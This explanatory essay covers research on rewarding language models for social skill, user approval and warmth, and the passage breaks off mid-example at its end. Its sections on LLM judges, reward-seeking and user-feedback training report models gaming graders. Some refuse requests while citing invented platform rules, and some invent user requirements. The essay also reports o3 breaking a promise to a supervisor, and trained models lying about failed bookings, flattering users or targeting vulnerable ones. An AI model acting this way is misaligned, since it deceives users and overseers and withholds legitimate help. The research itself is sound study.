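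Wang and colleagues trained four small models and tested them with four different conversation partners, all of them language models. These are the averages for one of the small models, Qwen2.5-7B, on scenarios of the kind it was trained on:

| Method | Goal achieved | Relationship change (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.3% | 31.1 |
| Imitating expert dialogues | 47.4% | 29.2 |
| Sotopia-RL | 48.6% | 26.0 |
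| SocialRL | 52.3% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.5, for reference | 69.0% | 38.8 |

Here Sotopia-RL made the model better at achieving its goals but worse at staying on good terms, while SocialRL improved both. Across four sets of scenarios and all four models, SocialRL raised goal achievement by an average of 9.2 percentage points. But on the hardest scenarios with GPT-5.5 as the partner, two of the four models scored lower on goal achievement after training. One of them, Qwen3-8B, fell from 6.58 to 5.94 out of 10.

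### Which parts of the reward did the work?

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the method and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5.5 as the partner in testing:

| Version | Goal achieved | Relationship change (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.5% | 45.8 |
| SocialRL in full | 63.3% | 51.6 |
| No turn scores, only the outcome | 53.2% | 46.0 |
| GRPO in place of PPO | 53.4% | 43.6 |
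| Without the score for goal progress | 55.3% | 48.6 |
| Without the score for sensitivity | 61.8% | 40.1 |
| Equal weights throughout | 58.7% | 47.2 |
| Best single set of weights | 60.9% | 46.8 |

Trained without the sensitivity score, the policy still achieved most of its goals but improved relationships less than the untrained model did. A social reward therefore seems necessary alongside a task reward, at least in scenarios where the two conflict.

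Replacing PPO with GRPO hurt performance almost as much as removing the turn scores altogether. PPO trains a second network to estimate how well a conversation is likely to go from its current state, and compares each turn with that estimate. The GRPO version compares each turn with an average over the whole group of conversations. Suppose that at the eighth turn one conversation is close to agreement, with an expected return of 0.9, and another has become a quarrel, with an expected return of 0.1. The average is 0.5. If a tactful reply raises the quarrel's expected return to 0.3, it earns +0.2 against PPO's estimate but −0.2 against the average, so GRPO discourages a reply that improved the conversation.

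Such errors add noise to training. Wang and colleagues derive the extra noise as

Δ = Σ E[ ‖∇ log π‖² · (V − b)² ]

where V is the value of the conversation's actual state and b is the baseline GRPO uses for that turn. The more the conversations in a group differ from one another, the larger Δ becomes. The derivation assumes that PPO's estimates are accurate, and poor estimates could cancel the advantage. The experiment also covers only one small model and one partner.

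### What a weighted sum can hide

When a task reward is added to social rewards, the reward with the larger weight can still contribute less to the total. SocialRL gives turn scores a weight of 0.3 and the outcome a weight of 1, but the turn score comes every turn and the outcome only once. In a 15-turn conversation with SocialRL's discount of 0.95 per turn, perfect turn scores are worth about 3.2 when discounted to the first turn, and success is worth about 0.49. Passing an additional 15% of the criteria on every turn would be worth about as much as achieving the goal.

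The formula may also reward stalling, because conversations can end early once the character reaches the goal and each extra turn adds a little to the reward. If the policy passes 80% of its criteria, the reward is about 2.6 for reaching agreement at turn 10 and about 3.1 at turn 15. The scoring model's instructions count needless stalling as a fault, so the incentive matters only if that model fails to detect the stalling. Wang and colleagues chose the weights by testing several combinations, which guards against settings that visibly hurt results but not against habits that their measures don't detect.

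One of the paper's examples raises a different doubt, about whether the goal score reflects the outcome. Ethan wants to get his friend Benjamin to take faster turns in a board game without offending him. When the untrained model plays Ethan, he is friendly and patient, and Benjamin himself proposes a one-minute limit. The judge gives Ethan 0 for the goal because he neither raised the problem nor suggested a solution. After training, Ethan proposes a timer, Benjamin suggests ninety seconds, and Ethan gets 1. The relationship score improves by 0.6 in both versions.

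The verdicts follow from the written goal of speaking up and proposing a solution. But the game speeds up either way, and many people would be happy with a partner who let them solve the problem themselves. Sotopia rewards a character for getting what it wants from someone else, which overlaps with good collaboration but is closer to negotiation.

### Rewarding both the amount and the quality of talk

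In a game with a shared goal, the social reward can depend more directly on the partner's experience. *CollabBench* (2026) trains a model to cooperate in Overcooked and in a game about household chores, with simulated partners whose personalities vary. An anxious partner may hesitate and send many messages, while another prefers to work alone. At each step the model writes its reasoning, a message and an action, and sending the message uses up a move.

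An efficiency reward scores the whole game by how well the pair completed the task. An *affective* reward scores each step:

affective reward = valid format + communication + interactivity

The policy earns 1 for valid format if its output is well formed, and 1 for communication if it sends a message. For interactivity, an AI judge rates from 0 to 1 how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the step was, given the partner's personality. The researchers meant the communication and interactivity terms to check each other, so that the policy couldn't score well by sending many empty messages.

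The judge's score is a weak check on empty messages because it is added to the reward for sending a message. An empty message that the judge rates 0.1 earns 1.1 from the two terms, while a silent action rated 0.9, such as fetching exactly what the partner needs, earns only 0.9. Any message scores at least as much as the best possible silent action. Only the efficiency reward, which falls when the policy wastes moves, discourages empty messages. Multiplying the two terms for messages would reduce the empty message's score from 1.1 to 0.1.

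Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way raised efficiency by 19.5% and the affective scores by 24.4% on average. The separate scores are more informative. These are for the household game, with the policy in the first of the two roles:

| | Untrained | Trained | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to finish (fewer is better) | 84.5 | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| Helpfulness | 1.22 | 1.43 | 2.66 |
| Trustfulness | 2.58 | 3.03 | 3.74 |
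| Empathy | 2.50 | 3.33 | 3.07 |

The small model scored higher than GPT-5.2 on empathy but only about half as high on helpfulness. It may have made real progress on empathy before helpfulness, or an AI judge may be easier to satisfy with sympathetic wording than with useful help. We can't tell which from the table, because the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judged the conversations and played the partners.

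A small human study supports the social reward. Fifteen participants played with the untrained model, the fully trained one and a version trained only for efficiency. Both trained versions finished in significantly fewer steps than the untrained model. Participants rated the fully trained model much higher for helpfulness, trust and empathy, and described the efficiency-only version as efficient but cold. In simulation, that version had gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. So training on an AI judge's scores can produce behavior that people notice and like. The researchers still found the trained model's communication and empathy imperfect, and they describe reward hacking of affective rewards as an open problem.

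### What a hundred dialogues can show

SocialRL has stronger evidence that its AI judges agree with people. Three annotators independently rated 100 dialogues, including 497 single turns. The correlation between their average rating and the AI judges' scores was 0.816 for turns, 0.930 for goal achievement and 0.946 for relationship change. These correlations are much higher than the roughly 0.5 between transcript-based predictions and clients' ratings of rapport, partly because the annotators were outsiders reading the same text as the judges, while the clients reported how they had felt.

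The audit supports using the judge to compare dialogues like the 100 it covered. Wang and colleagues don't state which policies produced those dialogues, which matters because training changes the dialogues. Suppose 1% of a policy's early conversations contain a trick that makes the judge score them too highly. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no examples, and one or two would hardly lower the correlation. But during training, a trick that gets top scores can spread from 1% of conversations to nearly all of them.

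Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether agreement on ordinary examples predicts what happens in training. They treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the source of correct verdicts and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9 on general requests. They then trained policies against the small judges and checked the results with the strong one. Agreement here is on a scale where 100 is perfect:

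| Judge used in training | Agreement with the strong judge | Strong judge's scores for the policy by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answers at once | 87.8 | Fell after an early peak |
| 14B, answers at once, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell in a similar way |
| 8B, reasons first, never saw the strong judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell in a similar way |
| 8B, reasons first, learned from the strong judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

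The judges in the second and last rows agreed with the strong judge almost equally well, but training against them had opposite results. In the runs that went wrong, the policies over-optimised against the judge they trained with, so its scores rose to nearly perfect while the strong judge's scores kept falling. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

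The apparent success in the last row came from outputs that refused the user's request and then praised the refusal. For example, one user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade writing text. It then marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and invented a rule that banned this particular request. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs and found the same strategy in all of them.

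The trick also worked on judges that weren't used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge, this policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Even after the researchers rewrote the strong judge's instructions to describe the trick, the judge failed to catch it.

Comparing answers was no safer than scoring them. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on the same section. It had learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the rival answer didn't. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these invented requirements as the user's real wishes. The policy learned this even though its training judge agreed with the strong judge on 94.8% of ordinary pairs. Tournaments may give steadier scores, but a policy can still exploit the judge's errors.

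None of this shows that SocialRL's judges were fooled. Liu and colleagues studied single replies to general requests, and only the policies built on Llama-3.1-8B did so well on Arena-Hard. But the trick became common only after about 700 to 1,000 training steps, while SocialRL ran for 100 iterations of about 1,000 dialogues each, so a longer run might have produced a similar trick.

### Learning what the grader wants

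A policy can stumble on a trick that scores well without any notion of being graded. A more general danger is that it learns to work out what its grader rewards and does that, regardless of what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

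The researchers, from the evaluation group Apollo Research and from OpenAI, therefore made the two come apart. They took a model and trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of Python code and that users prefer another. The second copy learned the reverse. The styles were equally correct, so the task itself gave no reason to choose either. The measure is

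gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader likes it and users don't) − (how often it uses that style when users like it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues calculate the gap from log odds to avoid distortion when a style is very common or very rare. As a check, they trained models to please a known party and confirmed that the method usually identified that party.

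They applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader in later stages when the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

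The same pattern appeared with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but finishing the job meant breaking that promise. A late version of the model broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed would score well.

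This finding comes from one training run, mostly on short programming exercises, so it isn't direct evidence about models trained for rapport. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to vary with context. But the finding is relevant to any plan to train with an AI judge. Tests can sometimes expose the difference between what the grader rewards and what the user needs in coding, whereas the judge's score may be the only measurement of whether a reply is tactful. A policy that has learned what the judge scores as tactful would pass every check that uses the same judge, but would not suit partners with a different idea of tact.

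### Which safeguards have worked?

The simplest safeguard is a second judge whose scores are not used in training. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the two judges' scores clearly moved apart whenever the training judge answered without reasoning, so a developer could have stopped training when the second judge's score peaked. This check failed when the training judge had learned from the second judge's reasoning, because the same trick then fooled both judges.

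A majority vote of several judges should be more reliable than a single judge if they make different mistakes. Suppose a given kind of trick fools each of three judges 10% of the time. It would fool a majority about 3% of the time if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they all failed on the same cases. One policy's trick fooled a small Qwen judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so judges from different developers can share a weakness. Adding judges is worth trying, but a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems.

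Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the gap at intervals during training, as an early warning that the policy is starting to follow the grader instead of the developer. They found an average gap of 86 percentage points in one coding style for a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The method is laborious, since the o3 study needed 36 retrained copies for each stage. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the invented documents may not have changed what the model believes.

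Measures that don't depend on the AI judge are more convincing, provided they cover social quality. In CollabBench's study with people, the fully trained model and the efficiency-only version took nearly the same number of steps, but participants rated them differently. The study had 15 participants, so it could detect only large effects.

Having people read fresh outputs has the best record so far. Human readers spotted the fake refusals immediately, although two strong AI judges had rated them highly. The outputs must come from the current policy, because an audit at step 500 would probably have missed a habit that became established after step 700. It also helps to read the highest-scoring conversations first, since tricks that raise the score will be more common there. A reader sampling at random would need to read about 300 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding a trick that occurs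 in 1% of conversations.

Social tricks may be harder to spot than an absurd refusal. In an illustration from CollabBench, the assistant tells a nervous partner, "I completely understand your anxiety." This may seem kind at first but become grating by the tenth time. The benchmark's judge grades long games in short segments to make its scores more consistent, so it could approve the sentence every time and miss the repetition. A person reading isolated excerpts would make the same mistake.

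## What goes wrong when users' approval or a warm manner is rewarded?

An AI judge can only estimate what a user would have liked, so a developer may prefer to ask the user. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, which give the developer free ratings from people who know what they wanted. But people often like *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with them or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, so training on their approval can make a model more sycophantic.

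### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

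The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes and the clicks may together have made the model sycophantic. Its account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so how much the clicks contributed is unknown. OpenAI's first and shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

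Before release, offline tests showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the automated tests and user trials than to the expert testers' concerns, and released the model. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake in the release.

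The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. It compared versions partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the update had just started using as a reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would have passed.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early use. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some versions early. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when user trials look good.

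### A small change in weights can tip the policy

Suppose the policy can write two kinds of reply to someone's draft. An honest reply has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.5, because some people dislike criticism. A flattering reply has a quality of 0.6 and an approval of 0.9. The reward is

reward = quality + w · approval

where w is the weight on approval. These numbers are illustrative:

| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
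|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

The flattering reply gets a higher reward once approval is weighted more than half as heavily as quality. Training can then change the policy's behavior a great deal, even though the rewards barely differ, because the group-relative method magnifies small differences between them.

The flattering reply can score higher even if nobody raises the weight on approval. Suppose that weight stays at 0.4, but other changes reduce the weight on quality from 1 to 0.7. The honest reply now scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.78. This resembles OpenAI's explanation, in which several changes that looked harmless weakened the main signal. OpenAI didn't give its weights, so the example shows only how such changes could lead a model to flatter.

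### Training on clicks and reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chatbots trained partly to earn "Love Reactions" from users, with different weights placed on those reactions. Messages that had earned them before often included a warm goodbye, and only the model with the highest weight began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies before this training, 2.0% with a moderate weight and 2.8% with the highest.

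Trying several weights limited the problem effectively, though the researchers consider this kind of reward hacking unsolved. The method also depends on someone noticing the bad habit, and a slight reluctance to disagree is much harder to find than repeated use of the word "bye", which anyone can count.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a more cautious use of clicks in a chatbot that was already serving the public. The team trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or click thumbs-up. In a small study, these predictions largely agreed with the team's preference reward model about which chatbot versions were better. But the team found them unsuitable as a direct reward, for several reasons:

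- People often skip the button when the model asks a clarifying question and react only to the final answer. The predictor therefore prefers long answers to questions.
- People tend to click at the end of a conversation, when thanks and wishes for a good night are common. The predictor learns to favour flattery.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, get a different proportion of positive clicks from others, such as making images. The predictor can do well by recognising the activity without judging the reply.
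- The predictor pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed in the previous turn.

The first problem penalises the questions that multi-turn training is meant to encourage. After an experiment with the predictors failed, the team used them only as extra scores for ranking replies the model had already written.

Ranking is safer because its effect is more limited. If a developer keeps the best of ten sampled replies, no kind of reply can become more than ten times as common in one round. A farewell that occurs in 1% of replies could rise to at most about 10%. But the effect can build up if the developer trains on the chosen replies and repeats the process.

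### Learning whom to manipulate

Rewarding approval can encourage worse behavior than flattery. Before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with ordinary safety training, on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used KTO, a method that suits thumbs-up data because it needs only single replies marked good or bad. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, received ratings, and was trained on the best and worst conversations.

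There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs. In the second, they asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error. In the third, they were unsure whether to try something risky. In the fourth, they asked about politics in a way that revealed their own opinion.

The policy learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it claimed success or tried to talk the person out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

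Williams and colleagues first made every simulated user reward harmful behaviour. They then made only some of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of the users, the policy learned to recognise them and give them that encouragement, while it gave everyone else proper advice. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that clue.

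This sort of targeting is hard to see in an average because 98% of the conversations are fine. In this setting, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Mixing in safety data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the policy stopped lying about bookings but learned the subtler fault of steering people away from making them.

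Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour. They admit that the setting with risky advice was unrealistic, because users who followed the harmful suggestion always had a good experience. The study therefore can't establish how many real people would give such ratings. It does show that a small minority may be enough for a policy to learn bad behaviour, and that a policy can exploit what users reveal about themselves as they talk. Paid raters usually reveal much less.

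### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how real people respond to sycophantic AI in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what someone had done or planned to do. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Across all the questions, models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% figure seems to mean percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design.

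The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model over eight turns. Half of the models endorsed the participant's actions and half disapproved of them. Participants whose model endorsed their actions felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and were less willing to repair the relationship, by about 0.5 points. They also rated the model's replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. Training on these ratings would therefore have reinforced the model that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

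These effects have limits as evidence about flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The study also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they later apologised.

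The other two experiments help with the second problem because they used written quarrels in which the Reddit community had found one person at fault. Participants imagined being that person and read a single reply. The effects were larger, and participants' sense of being right rose by about 2.0 and 1.5 points. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

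### How people rate conversations that may harm them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team led from Anthropic, studied what people ask for outside an experiment. They used a model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for *disempowerment potential*. This is their term for when a conversation could distort someone's picture of reality, replace their own moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on their values.

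Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of severely distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. That would still be 76,000 a day out of 100 million conversations. In some severe cases, the model endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, people asked it for complete messages to partners or answers for job applications, and seemed to use them unchanged. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software.

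The classifier came within one level of the human label more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts confusing moderate with severe as agreement. The exact rates are therefore less reliable than the contrast between relationships and software.

The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when the text showed that someone had adopted a false belief because of the conversation. Ratings were well below average when someone had acted against their own values or let the model override them, and those people often said they regretted it.

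People's ratings can reveal harm they have noticed, but not a false belief they still hold. If a model wrongly convinces a user that their neighbours are spying on them, and the user is pleased to have found out, they have no reason to complain. Developers therefore can't rely on complaints to correct the problem.

The comparison doesn't prove that people prefer disempowering replies. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. Someone who asks a chatbot to make all their decisions may like chatbots more than average.

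Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 requests designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 replies to each and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the full set. The preference model therefore didn't show the bias seen in users' clicks, but it also did little to filter out disempowering replies.

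### Does a warm manner make a model less accurate?

Instead of relying on users' ratings, a developer could train a model directly to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else this changes. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

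The researchers tested each model before and after on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. All of these questions had known answers. The warm models made more mistakes, and what else the user wrote affected how many more:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
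| The question and admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong answer that the user believes | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points is higher than the average increase on any of the four tests, the largest of which was 8.6 points. Still, all five models changed in the same direction. People who were both sad and mistaken were among the least likely to get a correct answer, though they may have needed one most.

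Retraining in general doesn't seem to cause the damage. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Except for the smallest, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. The researchers suspect that people who write warmly often avoid contradicting others, and that models learn the two habits together.

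But this training was imitation, not reinforcement learning, so there was no reward to penalise warm replies that were wrong. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have this effect, and instructing the models to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect. The study therefore gives strong reason to be wary of training for warmth alone, but it provides much less evidence about rewarding warmth and accuracy together, which the researchers suggest trying.

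### What approval is good for

Approval still has some value as a signal. OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The predictors in *CharacterFlywheel* ranked versions of the chatbot much as its preference model did. Approval is most trustworthy when people can see whether the help worked, as when a programmer accepts or rejects a suggested edit.

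People also ignore help they dislike. In the earlier example, suppose approval is also the probability that the writer acts on the reply. The honest reply then has an expected benefit of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The flattering reply has a higher expected benefit, 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, because the writer is more likely to use it, even though its advice is slightly worse.

A tactful reply can do better than both flattery and blunt criticism. Suppose it makes the same criticism but starts with what works in the draft, which keeps quality at 0.8 and raises approval to 0.7. Its expected benefit is then 0.56. It also gives the developer more room for error in weighting approval. Under the earlier formula, flattery beats the tactful reply only when approval counts for more than quality, whereas it beats the blunt one once approval counts for more than half as much as quality. A policy can learn the tactful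 reply only if training gives it credit for both the criticism and the tact.

There is some evidence that warmth and honesty can go together. Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of replies separately from whether the replies endorsed the person's actions. Endorsement made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, while warmth made no significant difference to either. A model could therefore kindly tell someone that they should apologise, although Ibrahim and colleagues show that ordinary training for warmth won't reliably produce such a model.

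People also differ in how much warmth they want. OpenAI conceded that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, and promised more ways to choose. Letting users choose the model's tone seems harmless, but if they could also choose how often it contradicts their false beliefs, the original problem would return, since the people who most need correction may turn it off.

### Asking again when the outcome is known

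A developer can keep ratings but change when people give them. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three in stock has it. An honest assistant tells them so, and they leave slightly disappointed. If a dishonest assistant claims that the first television has 8K, the shopper buys it and gives a top rating before discovering the problem at home.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating is partly a forecast of how things will turn out, and that the policy can influence this forecast. In simplified form, with U for how well things really turn out for the person:

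immediate rating = E[ U, given what the person now believes ]

hindsight rating = E[ U, given what follows from the person's choice ]

A policy can raise the rating a person gives before seeing the outcome by making them too optimistic, but it can raise the rating they give afterward only by leading them to a better choice. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could hurt people, so Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate the person's decision and its consequences before asking for the rating. The simulation can be wrong, but if the simulator isn't given the policy's claims, the policy can't improve its rating by misleading the simulator.

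They trained shopping assistants in both ways, with a larger model playing the customer. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and the customer's actual benefit fell below zero. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two trained assistants. People asked about the products, decided, rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met their needs, and rated it again:

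| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing counted as a benefit of 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. A suitable product counted as 1 if it was the cheapest that met the need, and less if a cheaper one would have done. On this scale, people helped by the first assistant would on average have been better off buying nothing. Before they knew the outcome, they rated it as highly as the other one, so a developer couldn't have used immediate ratings to decide which assistant to release.

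This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because it includes real people and an objective result. But shopping is an easy case. The computer can check whether a product has 8K resolution, and the participants chose from prepared questions and answers. For someone who asks whether to apologise to their sister, the simulator would have to predict how the sister would react. If it wrongly predicted that apologies always work, training would teach the policy to recommend them every time. The advice could then be bad even though the policy had no incentive to deceive anyone. Liang and colleagues accept that complicated situations will need better simulations.

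### Would long-term satisfaction be safer?

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Measuring satisfaction later helps when later events reveal a mistake. The shopper will find out about the television, and a job applicant may learn that the praised letter led to no interviews.

Surveying users' satisfaction months later helps much less when nothing has happened to reveal the mistake. Sharma and colleagues found people who had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted others because of beliefs Claude had validated, and most of them still expressed those beliefs rather than regret. They might report being just as grateful three months later.

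Rewarding a model for how often people come back would be worse. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people were about 13% more inclined to return to the flattering model, so this would favour the same behaviour as a reward for thumbs-up. A delayed measure is safer if it records what happened, such as whether the letter led to an interview or whether the sisters are speaking again, instead of how the person feels about the model. These results arrive slowly, so they are more practical for checking a model than for training it.

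### Tests that can block a release

Sycophancy was still a problem in October 2026, when Sandle (2026), in *Why do large language models agree with users*, described it as a weakness of many of the most sophisticated models. Later that month, Coirault (2026), in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*, reported that a research team had managed to curb it. Most detailed measurements of how often models flatter people come from older models such as GPT-4o, so they can't show whether the newest models flatter less.

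A release test can measure the current model directly, and part of it is easy to build. Ibrahim and colleagues asked each question with and without a wrong belief or an expression of sadness. If a model answers the plain question correctly but gets it wrong when the user expresses sadness and a wrong belief, it is fairly clear that those additions caused the error. Personal advice has no answer key, but developers can test models on cases where people largely agree, such as the Reddit quarrels.

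Ready-made tests aren't enough, because they didn't detect the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced. The researchers recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training. A developer should also include many conversations with people who are lonely, dependent or in distress, even if they are a small share of users, and should not use the test scores as part of the reward.

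Someone must also be willing to act on a bad result. OpenAI had a warning in April 2025 and released the model anyway. Its new policy of blocking releases over such warnings will sometimes delay a good model because a few testers dislike its tone. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers' concerns prove justified, but these delays seem acceptable when the alternative is to test the model on everyone who uses ChatGPT.

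## Can parts of teamwork be turned into verifiable tasks?

Users' approval is a risky reward because it depends on what users believe. Some researchers instead build tasks in which a program has enough information to calculate the value of a single cooperative act. The hand-over bonus in Overcooked rewarded one kind of help this way. Newer methods score agents for sharing information, asking for it and contributing to a result, nearly always with AI partners.

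### Splitting a table between team members

The most detailed attempt is CoSIR, a method from *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In its task, a team has to choose the best of four options. Each option is rated −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes, and the best option has the highest total. Two to four agents, all played by the policy, each see part of the table of ratings and discuss it in ordinary language for several rounds.

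The program works out how probable the correct option should look to each agent. It considers every complete table that fits the ratings the agent has seen or heard, and calculates the share in which the correct option wins. Chen and colleagues define *team surprisal* as

Φ = − Σ log₂ P(correct option, given what agent i knows)

An agent that should give the correct option a 25% chance adds 2 bits to Φ, one that should give it 50% adds 1 bit, and one that should be certain of it adds nothing. The value of a message is how much it lowers Φ.

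### One message that changes the choice

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have to choose between two warehouses for relief supplies. All three know the road ratings, and each knows one other attribute:

| | Road (everyone) | Building (Ana) | Staff (Ben) | Power (Cara) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hilltop | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Hilltop is better, but Ben can't tell. There are 81 ways to fill in the four ratings he hasn't seen, and 16 of them are ties, which the game doesn't allow. Central is better in 50 of the remaining 65 and Hilltop in 15, so Ben should give Hilltop a 23% chance. Cara should also give it 23%, and Ana should give it 77%. If they voted now, Central would win two to one.

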